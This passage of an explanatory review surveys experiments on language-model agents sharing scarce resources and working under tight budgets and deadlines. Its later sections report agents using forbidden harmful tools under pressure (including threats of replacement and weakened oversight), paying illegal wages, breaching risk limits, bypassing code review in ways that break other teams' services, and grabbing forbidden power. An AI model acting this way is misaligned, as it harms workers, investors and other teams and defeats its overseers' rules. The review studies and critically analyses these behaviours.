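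In DECIDE-SIM, the amount of harm agents did changed with the supply of resources, but the amount of help hardly did, much as spite and cooperation did not change together among the Namibian herders. The comparison is loose because the herders gained nothing by destroying income, while the agents gained power by doing harm. None of the simulations varies the supply independently of how the other agents behave, so they cannot show whether scarcity makes language models more responsive to generous partners, as it seemed to for the students Luo, Qiu and colleagues tested.

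The human studies also differ in how long the shortage lasted. The students were short of tokens for one session, which is comparable to a model reading about a famine in its prompt. The herders made their living from the land they came from, so their behaviour may reflect habits and expectations formed over many years. They are closer to a model trained under scarcity, although the two areas may have differed in other ways.

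## Language model groups sharing a limited resource

In most of the survival simulations, holding back did not increase the later supply. When a resource regrows from whatever is left, a group that takes less now can harvest more in total. Experiments with such resources can therefore show whether language models fail to cooperate or simply misjudge how much they can take. The models' weights also stay fixed in these experiments.

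### A lake that doubles every month

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that many later studies build on. Five agents, all running the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, the simulation announces them, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish population collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions replace the fish with pasture or clean river water and keep the same arithmetic.

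A full lake can lose half its fish and recover completely, so each agent can safely take 10 tons. If each takes 12, the group removes 60 tons, and the remaining 40 grow to 80. A second catch of 60 leaves 20, which grow to 40, too few for another catch of 60 in the third month. The agents can also take too little. If each takes 6 tons, 70 remain, but the lake can't hold the 140 they would become.

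Most of the fifteen models emptied the stock almost immediately. GPT-4o did best, lasting the full year in 8 of 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4 Turbo with 6. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit, GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

Much of the overuse looks like bad arithmetic rather than greed. When the models chose a catch alone, none chose a sustainable one more than 30% of the time, and the models that did better on this test also kept the shared stock alive longer. Overuse rose by about 22% when agents could not talk, since they mostly used conversations to agree on limits. When Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, the stock survived four months longer on average.

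They call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gives the agent the answer to the arithmetic problem. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing experiment with some newer models, and its results suggest that this answer matters a great deal. Each agent could catch at most 120 tons over the year.

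| Model | Months survived | Catch per agent | Months, with the added sentence | Catch, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12 | 120 | 12 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 119 | 12 | 120 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 71 | 12 | 116 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 20 | 12 | 120 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 23 | 12 | 66 |

The sentence stopped GPT-4o mini from emptying the lake. It also raised GPT-4o's catch from about 6 tons a month to almost the full 10. An appeal to conscience alone would be unlikely to make a cautious agent fish more. Another *Reproducibility Study* of GovSim (Silverio, Chezan and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that explicit numbers worked better than abstract ethical prompts.

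*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (Van Erven, Zafeirakis et al., 2025) reports that reasoning models also did better at managing a shared resource than general models of similar size, although reasoning models often free-ride in public goods games. The two results are compatible because even a selfish fisher benefits from preserving the fish stock.

Curvo and colleagues also tested groups that mixed models. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o mini agent sustained the fishery for the full year in all three runs. GPT-4o mini overfished in the first month, then agreed to a limit of 10 tons after the others proposed it. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o mini agents, one run of three lasted the year. With two DeepSeek-V3 agents and three GPT-4o mini agents, every run ended in the first month. A majority that understands the problem can teach other agents to limit their catch, but only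 if the fish stock lasts until the agents first talk.

In another version, the agents had to clear rubbish from a shared house instead of catching fish. The arithmetic was equivalent, but eight of eleven models succeeded in every run, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishery. Agents sometimes discussed taking turns at the chore, which they never did with fish. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from human habits around housework.

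Neither study varied how fast the resource grew, so they show how models handle only one level of scarcity. Researchers still use the set-up. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), for example, is about self-governance in a GovSim commons.

### How much restraint a stock demands

Doubling is generous, and real fisheries recover more slowly. The usual model is logistic regrowth, in which the stock at the start of the next round is

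*R*(*t* + 1) = *R* + *rR*(1 − *R*/*K*).

This is the regrowth formula from the first section, where *R* is the stock left after the harvest. The stock grows slowly when it is small, because few fish are breeding, and when the lake is nearly full, because there is little room. Growth therefore peaks when the lake is half full.

Gupta and colleagues use a lake that holds 300 units, ten agents, and growth rates of 0.2 (harsh) and 0.6 (rich). The rule gives these figures:

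| | Harsh (*r* = 0.2) | Rich (*r* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest regrowth per round | 15 | 45 |
| Largest lasting catch per agent | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Share of the stock that this catch removes | 9% | 23% |
| Rounds to recover from 30 to 150 without fishing | 12 | 5 |

In GovSim, by comparison, agents can remove 50% every month. If a group starts with 165 units in the harsh lake and takes 45 per round, the rich lake's limit, the stock before each harvest falls to 134, then 102, 66 and 25, so the fifth harvest fails. A slow-growing stock requires more restraint and also makes mistakes much more dangerous, because the group may starve while it waits for the fish to return.

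### Altruists who starve beside a full lake

In the simulation by Gupta and colleagues, agents choose how much effort to put into fishing, and the catch is proportional to effort times the current stock. After the harvest, they can punish one another, learn how their peers have fared, and choose a group norm. The prompts do not explain how effort affects the lake, so agents have to work this out from results, which makes the task harder than GovSim.

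Gupta and colleagues first ran simple rule-based agents. Altruistic agents started with low effort and selfish agents with high effort. In the harsh lake, all-altruistic groups survived longest. In the rich lake, mixed groups did best, and selfish groups outlasted altruistic ones.

They then gave language models a starting attitude, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Take as much as you can before others do". Seven models each played ten runs per condition, with at most 50 rounds per run.

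| Model | Harsh lake | Rich lake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Longer from an altruistic start | Close to 50 rounds, especially from a selfish start |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o | Longer from an altruistic start | About 30 rounds from any start |
| Four smaller models | Early collapse from any start | Often longer from a selfish start |

The results under harsh conditions are noisy, and only GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B differed reliably from each other. In the rich lake, the model explained 28% of the variation in survival time, while the starting attitude explained only 2%.

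A run ends when the stock collapses or the first agent starves, so altruistic groups can fail in the rich lake by taking too little. Suppose each agent needs 4 units per round and the lake has the rich growth rate. If all ten agents take only 2, the lake settles at about 262 of its 300 units after each harvest, but each agent draws 2 units per round from its savings, so one that started with 20 runs out after ten rounds. If all ten take 4, the lake settles at 200 units and every agent gets enough to eat.

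Restraint of this kind isn't cooperation under the definition used here, because it doesn't raise the group's total. Whether a fixed catch is modest or greedy also depends on the stock. Two units per agent is too little to live on in this example, but it would still drain the harsh lake, which can replace at most 15 units per round.

The agents adjusted their norms as they searched for the right level of effort. In one example from the rich lake, both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o began by recommending full effort. DeepSeek-R1 had cut this to 0.6 by round 10 and later allowed 0.65. GPT-4o lowered its recommendation more slowly and then stayed at "0.6 or lower", a rule with no minimum. DeepSeek-R1's agents also voted to support the poorest villagers from a common fund, although the simulation gave them no way to transfer fish.

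These results show which attitudes suit each lake, but they don't establish which attitudes scarcity produces, because Gupta and colleagues assigned the starting attitudes and mainly measured how long groups survived. They also do not list the upkeep among their parameters. If it was above 1.5 units per round, restraint could not have kept all ten agents alive indefinitely in the harsh lake, and some of the "collapses" there are not evidence about cooperation.

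### Punishing, copying and voting

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities can preserve shared resources if they monitor use, punish violations and make their own rules. Gupta and colleagues built versions of these institutions into their simulation.

Their evidence on punishment comes from the rule-based agents. Each agent sometimes inspects a random peer and may fine that peer for catching more than the group's limit. When the experimenters switched punishment off at round 15, the stock ran down faster. Larger fines generally lengthened survival when the stock's growth rate was between 0.25 and 0.75. They made less difference outside this range, presumably because stocks that grow very slowly are hard to save and those that grow very fast need little protection.

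The framework allows for costly punishment, but the published settings for the rule-based runs put the punisher's cost at zero, which removes the usual puzzle of why anyone would sacrifice anything to enforce a rule that benefits everybody. Gupta and colleagues describe altruistic agents as more willing to punish than selfish ones, yet the listed punishment probabilities are at most 0.1 for altruists and 0.4 to 0.5 for selfish agents. If the listed values are right, selfish groups had stricter enforcement as well as higher catches, so the two groups differed in enforcement as well as generosity.

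Rule-based agents also copy successful peers. An agent meets a random peer and adopts its strategy with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−δ × (peer's payoff − own payoff))).

With δ at 0.1, a rule-based agent copies a peer that is 20 units richer 88% of the time, an equally rich one half the time, and one that is 20 units poorer 12% of the time. Language models only read about their peers' results and draw their own conclusions. Rule-based agents set the group norm at the median of everyone's proposed limits, while language models propose rules in words and vote on them.

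Gupta and colleagues removed peer information, voting or both for three of the language models. Groups with neither lasted an average of 16.2 rounds across both lakes and all starting attitudes, compared with 17.6 for groups with only peer information and 27.1 for groups with only voting. Groups that started selfish and had only voting lasted 38.2 rounds, sometimes longer than groups with both.

Copying is risky in a commons because the richest agent early on is often the one that overfished most, and imitating it spreads overfishing before the damage shows. A vote makes the agents consider what everyone should do, much like the sentence that Piatti and colleagues added. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while the other two models' groups lasted 32.3. Agents can ignore the winning rule, so the vote works more like a conversation than a law. Gupta and colleagues did not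 test the language models without punishment, so it is unclear how much the threat of a fine contributed.

### Demand just above the supply

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) varied scarcity much more carefully. Four copies of a model each run a household that produces electricity by day and needs it at night. Every night each household is 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) short, so the group is 11 kWh short. A household can draw on a shared reserve, which follows the logistic rule, holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. It can also contribute its surplus, switch off some appliances, or fall back on the public grid, which it is instructed to limit.

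The agents cannot talk, punish or vote. Their prompt contains an instruction to keep their own electricity running and a warning that heavy use of the reserve can reduce its future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to preserve the reserve.

The four main conditions differ only in regrowth rate. The reserve can replace up to 13.75 kWh per round at the highest rate, which is more than the households need, and up to 9.17 kWh at the lowest. The table shows the reserve gap, which is how far the reserve fell below half its capacity, averaged over 24 rounds. A reserve that stayed at a quarter of its capacity throughout would have a gap of 0.5.

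| Model | Need is 80% of peak regrowth | 100% | 110% | 120% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

Each figure is an average of ten runs, and within each model every run at 110% had a larger gap than every run at 100%. At 120%, 29 of 30 runs ended with an effectively empty reserve, and the households then needed the grid far more. The effect doesn't depend on slow regrowth, since the gaps were even larger when Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues restored fast regrowth and raised the households' needs to match.

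The conditions with enough energy are useful controls, which many of the survival simulations lacked. They show that the prompt alone does not make these agents drain the reserve. Scarcity may not have made the agents greedier, though, because agents that took the 11 kWh they needed every night would also leave the reserve healthy in the first two conditions and drain it in the others.

Such agents would drain the reserve sooner than the models did. At the lowest regrowth rate, they would empty it in round 10, according to a rough calculation that ignores wear and any charge in the households' own batteries at the start. The models' groups took 14 to 20 rounds on average. The models may have held back a little, though stored charge could also explain the delay.

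The households needed to save only slightly more. At the lowest rate, their need exceeds the peak regrowth by 1.83 kWh, or 0.46 kWh per household. They could have closed this gap if each had switched off less than 5% of its nightly use from the first round, while the reserve was still half full. Once the reserve has shrunk, it regrows less and the same saving is no longer enough.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what optimising agents would do in the same world, although they considered only simple fixed policies. A planner acting for the whole group preserves the reserve. Purely selfish agents also preserve it if they value each round at 95% of the one before, which makes service ten rounds away worth 60% of service today. If they value each round at 90% of the one before, service ten rounds away is worth only 35%, and they drain the reserve about as badly as the language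 models did. The language models' failure therefore looks more like short-sightedness than selfishness, although poor arithmetic or the lack of any way to agree on limits could produce the same pattern.

At the lowest regrowth rate, high reasoning effort cut Gemini's gap from 0.46 to 0.10 but made no reliable difference to GPT or Grok. The experiment did not test communication or voting, which would be the obvious things to try given the results from GovSim and from Gupta and colleagues.

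### Idle capacity after a recovery

If agents learn to hold back when a resource is scarce, they might keep doing so after it recovers. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment, run in October 2026, that may seem to show this. Each of 16 agents had one computing job and a choice of two servers. Server A was down for two rounds, then recovered and could take six jobs per round. Server B could take two per round throughout. The status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed A as unavailable with only two rounds left before the deadline.

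In one test, Ezaki and colleagues had the agents use only B until A recovered and then let them choose. With the basic instructions, or with a reminder of the rules, two models never tried A in 1,152 decisions. Adding 69 words to explain that A might recover led most of the agents to try it, if the report also gave a separate time stamp for each server. The agents therefore avoided A because they had no reason to think it was working, not because they were leaving it for others.

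Sharing proof that server A worked created a different problem, as the agents then divided themselves poorly between the two servers. Nine jobs remained, and the servers together could finish eight. All nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose A, which finished six jobs while B went unused. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol did much the same. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite leaned towards B, the smaller server, and completed fewer than five jobs on average.

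Identical agents with identical information tend to make the same choice, even when each would do better by choosing differently from the rest. If each agent independently picked option A about 74% of the time, the group would finish 7.4 jobs on average. Ezaki and colleagues put a different random number in each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. Sol's average rose from 6.0 to 7.25 jobs and Gemini's from 5.0 to 7.25, both close to 7.4, but Haiku still always chose A. When everyone in a group got the same number, Sol's average fell to 5.1.

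So a group can leave capacity unused without any norm of restraint. The experiment cannot show whether such a norm would outlast scarcity. Every decision used a fresh prompt with only a short record of the agent's own requests, and server capacity does not depend on how many jobs the agents hold back. A better test would let groups vote on harvest limits in a lake whose stock regrows slowly, then speed up the regrowth and see whether the groups raise the limits. In Gupta and colleagues' study, altruistic agents sometimes starved in the rich lake, which suggests that an overcautious norm can persist, but the experimenters had made those agents altruistic from the start. Trained agents in the commons game did keep a habit that came from scarcity, as they continued attacking after the apples recovered.

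### Seven small models and a crowded resource

Johnson's experiment also centers on crowding. Seven agents repeatedly compete for a resource with room for between one and six of them. The agents run on very small language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model receives the number of agents that tried to get access in recent rounds and predicts the number for the next round. Code outside the model then uses that prediction to calculate how likely it is that there will be room. A "follower" tends to try for access when its model predicts room, and an "anti-follower" tends to do the opposite.

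Johnson compares five kinds of population. In the simplest, agents choose independently at random. Others add different models, learning, or a rule that groups similar agents into "tribes". When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, the simplest population overloaded the resource least often. When there was more room, diverse agents that learned did best, with almost no overload. Tribes reduced overload when the resource was scarce, because they limited how many agents moved together, but slightly increased it when the resource was plentiful.

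Learning makes small changes to only one number, which sets how closely an agent follows its model's prediction, and does not change the language model's weights. Johnson mentions a companion study by Mori and colleagues in which larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse in the same game.

The comparison with the simplest population is less fair than it looks. Its agents try for access with a probability equal to the true capacity divided by the number of agents, so the experimenter has already solved most of the problem for them. To see how much this matters, compare them with seven agents that know nothing and flip a fair coin. Basic probability gives the chance of overload in each case:

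| Room for | Agents given the right rate | Agents flipping a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The coin-flippers, which have no intelligence, do worse up to a capacity of three and better from four onwards, the same crossover that Johnson found. About half of them try for access in each round, whatever the capacity. Johnson's tribal population behaved similarly, with three or four agents usually trying. At a capacity of one, it overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time. The crossover may therefore depend less on sophistication than on whether demand adjusts to capacity. Comparisons among the more complex populations avoid this problem and still suggest that learning made overload worse under scarcity.

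Overload is also a failure to coordinate rather than a form of predation. An agent scores a point if it gets access when there is room, or if it stays out when too many others try. At a capacity of one, followers in the tribal population did best, winning 84% of rounds. Their models seldom predicted room, so they mostly stayed out while the anti-followers crowded in.

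## Working agents given tight budgets and deadlines

Operators usually limit the turns, tokens, time or money that an AI agent can use to fix code or book travel. If the limit is tight, the agent may stop giving help that its own task doesn't require, break a rule, or harm someone. A programmer with an hour left might ignore a colleague's question, skip a mandatory review, or release a change that breaks another team's service. Ignoring the question breaks no rule, and skipping the review hurts nobody if the code is sound, so a count of broken rules can be a poor measure of exploitation.

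The limits in these experiments apply at run time, unlike token penalties during training.

### Fewer turns, fewer favours

*The Helpful Agent Problem* placed two agents in a shared code repository. Each agent can edit only the files it owns and has to ask a reviewer for any change it needs in the other's. One agent, the requester, needs such changes for its tasks, while the other, the owner, can finish its tasks alone. After two tasks the reviewer stops responding, but the owner can still make the requester's change without review. The study counts this as a favour, because each agent scores points only for its own tasks and the roles stay fixed within a run, so the owner can't expect anything in return.

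To test the effect of scarcity, the experimenters limited the owner's turns. Both agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, with 20 runs per condition.

| Owner's turns per task | Tasks with a favour |
|---|---|
| 15 | 86% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 4 | 0% |
| 4, with an instruction to help | 87% |

With four turns and no instruction, the owner succeeded at 98% of its own tasks but did no favours for the other agent. The last row suggests that it could usually have done both. There, the owner still had four turns but was told to finish its own task first and then make any change the other agent had asked for, and it did so in 87% of tasks.

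However, besides asking for help, the instruction pointed out that the owner could do both jobs in a single response and that requests addressed to the reviewer counted too. Some of the recovery may therefore come from showing the owner how to fit the extra work in. The result also comes from only one model. With 15 turns, the owner gives up almost nothing by doing a favour, because unused turns earn no points. The high rate there is therefore weaker evidence of cooperation than help given at a real sacrifice would be.

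Doing fewer favours also had a benefit, because every favour bypassed the review. Half the tasks were traps, in which the obvious change would break a service belonging to an absent team. In one trap, the requester needs a larger page size. The obvious change is to raise the shared limit from 100 to 1,000, which affects every team, and the safe alternative is to add a separate setting for the requester. Every trap had a safe alternative like this, but about 45% of the favours on traps did harm when the owner had its usual 15 turns, and the rate was similar with eight turns. If favours are as common on traps as on other tasks, 100 traps would lead to about 38 harmful changes with 15 turns, 19 with eight and none with four.

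This safety hurt the requester, which could hardly ever finish its task without the owner's change. A working reviewer largely removes this trade-off. In a separate comparison, keeping the reviewer available throughout cut favours from 54% to zero and raised the requester's success rate from 54% to 93%, while the owner's fell from 99% to 96%.

A rule against edits that an agent's own task didn't need also eliminated favours, even when the agent had enough turns. A count of favours alone may therefore not distinguish an owner with too few turns from one that respects the workflow. Whether the favours did harm also depended on the model. With the usual number of turns, Claude Sonnet 5.5 broke another team's service in at most 1.4% of its favours on trap tasks.

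### Forbidden tools and rising pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pressure makes models break an explicit rule. Each of its 979 scenarios gives an agent a task and two simulated tools for completing it. One tool is safe, and the agent's instructions forbid the other and describe the serious damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, with a note that the agent did not cause it. Only the forbidden tool can finish the task, so the right response is to give up.

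The agent then receives twelve messages urging it to finish. Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure:

- Time: the deadline gets closer.
- Resource deprivation: the agent has less computing power, memory or reliable data.
- Financial: the organisation stands to lose more money.
- Self-preservation: the organisation may restrict or replace the agent.
- Power-seeking: success would bring the agent more authority.
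- Evaluation awareness: oversight weakens, and the chance of getting caught falls.

Sehwag and colleagues graded each kind of pressure on five scales and raised the levels from message to message. For example, a deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, and the senders become more senior, from automated systems to executives. The agent gets up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 12 after each message, for a maximum of 156 turns. The run ends early if the agent uses the forbidden tool.

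On average, the twelve models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% with it. The table shows time and resource pressure separately from the other four kinds. All figures are percentages.

| Model | No pressure | Time | Resource deprivation | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 12.6 | 11.9 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 15.9 | 17.3 | 9.9 |
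| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 44.4 | 49.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 80.2 | 70.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 81.8 | 81.2 | 78.0 |
| All twelve models | 18.6 | 46.4 | 48.2 | 46.3 |

On average, messages about scarce time or computing power worked about as well as messages about money, authority or weak oversight. There is little sign that scarcity has a special effect. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 did break the rule most often under time and resource pressure, but Gemini 2.0 Flash broke it least often under resource pressure. (All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.)

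The forbidden tool's name mattered more than the kind of pressure. Giving it a harmless-sounding name raised the average from 46.9% to 64.2%, although the warnings about its consequences stayed the same. The most and least effective kinds of pressure differed by only about six points.

The overall rise may also exaggerate the effect of pressure. The figure without pressure covers one round of up to 12 turns, while the final figure covers 13 rounds in which the safe tool keeps failing. If GPT-4o had a 4.7% chance of using the forbidden tool in every round, whatever the messages contained, it would have used the tool at least once in 46.5% of scenarios by the end (1 − 0.953^13), close to the actual figure of 46.1%.

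That match is partly a coincidence, because GPT-4o's violations were not spread evenly. About 22% of them came in the round after the first and mildest message, whereas about 10% would have if the chance of a violation had stayed constant. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation predicts 39%, half the 77.8% that Sehwag and colleagues observed. So the messages probably mattered, but measuring how much of the increase came from pressure rather than repeated failure would require a comparison with twelve neutral messages.

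### Goals that the rules put out of reach

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, adapted 1,000 tasks in travel planning, web browsing, tool use and medicine so that the most obvious way to succeed breaks a rule. In one, a traveller has to reach Tokyo by 9 a.m., the rules forbid flying, and the fastest train arrives five hours late. Some tasks are deliberately impossible within the rules, and for those a well-explained refusal counts as success.

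They measure rule-keeping as the share of applicable rules that the agent follows at each step, averaged over all steps. An agent that follows four of four rules in one step and two of four in the next scores 0.75.

| Model | Rule-keeping, low → high pressure | Goal success, low → high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.711 → 0.545 | 0.609 → 0.690 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 → 0.468 | 0.663 → 0.585 |
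| Llama 3 70B | 0.431 → 0.397 | 0.481 → 0.500 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 → 0.328 | 0.122 → 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 → 0.322 | 0.131 → 0.092 |

Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents strategically trade safety for success. GPT-4o's scores fit this conclusion, and Llama's might, but the other three models followed fewer rules and also succeeded less often. Even GPT-4o's gain is hard to interpret, because the success score counts both justified refusals and goals that agents reached by breaking rules.

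Asking GPT-4o to check its own plan for violations did not help. Its rule-keeping score fell by 0.180 under pressure with the check and by 0.166 without it. Showing the planning agent only a short summary of its situation worked somewhat better. A separate model call wrote the summary, leaving out the urgent language and raw error messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score then fell by 0.125 instead of 0.224, and GPT-4o's by 0.146 instead of 0.166. The rules and goals had not changed, so part of the original decline probably came from the urgent wording and the growing record of failures in the agent's prompt.

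The scores also combine rules of very different importance, so a lower average means more rule-breaking but not necessarily more harm. A hotel below the required rating inconveniences a traveller, whereas unauthorised medical treatment could injure a patient.

### When meeting a target hurts someone

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, come closer to measuring exploitation. In one simulation, eight models set wages over 30 periods. The labour-cost target became stricter every ten periods, while in a control version it never changed. In the last ten periods, the stricter target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320, so no legal wage could meet it.

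Five of the eight models then paid illegal wages, in 47% to 100% of their decisions. None had done so in the first 20 periods, and none did so in the control version. The change was sudden because the target moved in steps. Making the target stricter within the legal range had no effect, so the change apparently depended on whether a legal option could still meet the target.

In another simulation, the models managed investments under a limit on risky holdings. Once no permitted trade could meet the target for returns, all eight broke the limit at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke it in 90% to 100% of their decisions, yet they never underpaid a worker in the earlier simulation. A model that readily breaks a financial rule may still hold back when a particular person would lose money. This is only suggestive, since the two simulations differ in other ways and the limit protects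 investors too.

The companies in these simulations never run out of anything, so the pressure comes from a target rather than from strict scarcity. A tight budget can create the same conflict. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes this conflict in purchasing, where choosing a certified supplier uses up money the agent is supposed to save. Following the rule then counts against the goal, even if nobody asks the agent to break it.

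### Stated limits and real ones

Both studies mostly told agents about shortages without imposing them. Sehwag and colleagues never took computing power away from an agent, and agents given a one-hour deadline had as many turns as those given six months. Jiang and Tang acknowledge that their pressure was also largely textual, though some of their tasks really were impossible. In a preliminary test without urgent language, they lengthened travel-planning tasks to more than 50 steps and made the tools unreliable. The agents' plans then met fewer requirements, but the agents may simply have lost track of the rules over so many steps.

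| Study | Source of pressure | Was the limit real? | Response measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Helpful Agent Problem* | Fewer turns | Yes, and the prompt announced it | Dropping help; harm caused by favours |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Messages about time, resources and four other concerns | No | Breaking a rule |
| Jiang and Tang | Urgency and blocked options | Partly | Breaking a rule |
| Ling and colleagues | Rising targets | Yes, within the simulation | Breaking a rule, including one that protects workers |

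Enforcing a limit on an agent and telling the agent about it can have different effects. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tested the two separately in 5,835 runs, in which two open models repaired faulty programs. Telling the agent its token budget lowered the success rate by 2.8 percentage points at a medium limit and 4.2 points at a tight one, compared with adding an unrelated sentence to the prompt. The first difference could be chance, and the second is borderline statistically significant. The unrelated sentence itself raised success by 7.2 points compared with adding nothing, so without that control a researcher could have concluded that agents benefit from knowing their budget. The experiment measured only repairs, and announcing a budget might still make agents help less or break more rules.

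Agents can also fail to notice a real limit until it ends the run. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had a budget of 5 million tokens, and many used it up before submitting their work. Some did substantially better when the experimenters let them continue, so poor budgeting had hurt their results. An agent that doesn't track its budget has no reason to ration its help or look for shortcuts as the budget runs out.

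In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, the owner's prompt stated the number of turns, and a reminder before each turn showed how many were left. But the 86% rate for 15 turns matches the study's ordinary run, whose standard prompt doesn't mention a turn limit, so the fall to 43% may partly reflect the countdown itself. The comparison between eight turns and four can't separate the effect of the real limit from that of the stated number either, because the two changed together. An owner that had 15 turns but believed it had four might also stop helping. This is plausible because some models in the survival simulations took more forbidden power when they started with less energy, even though they still had enough to survive.
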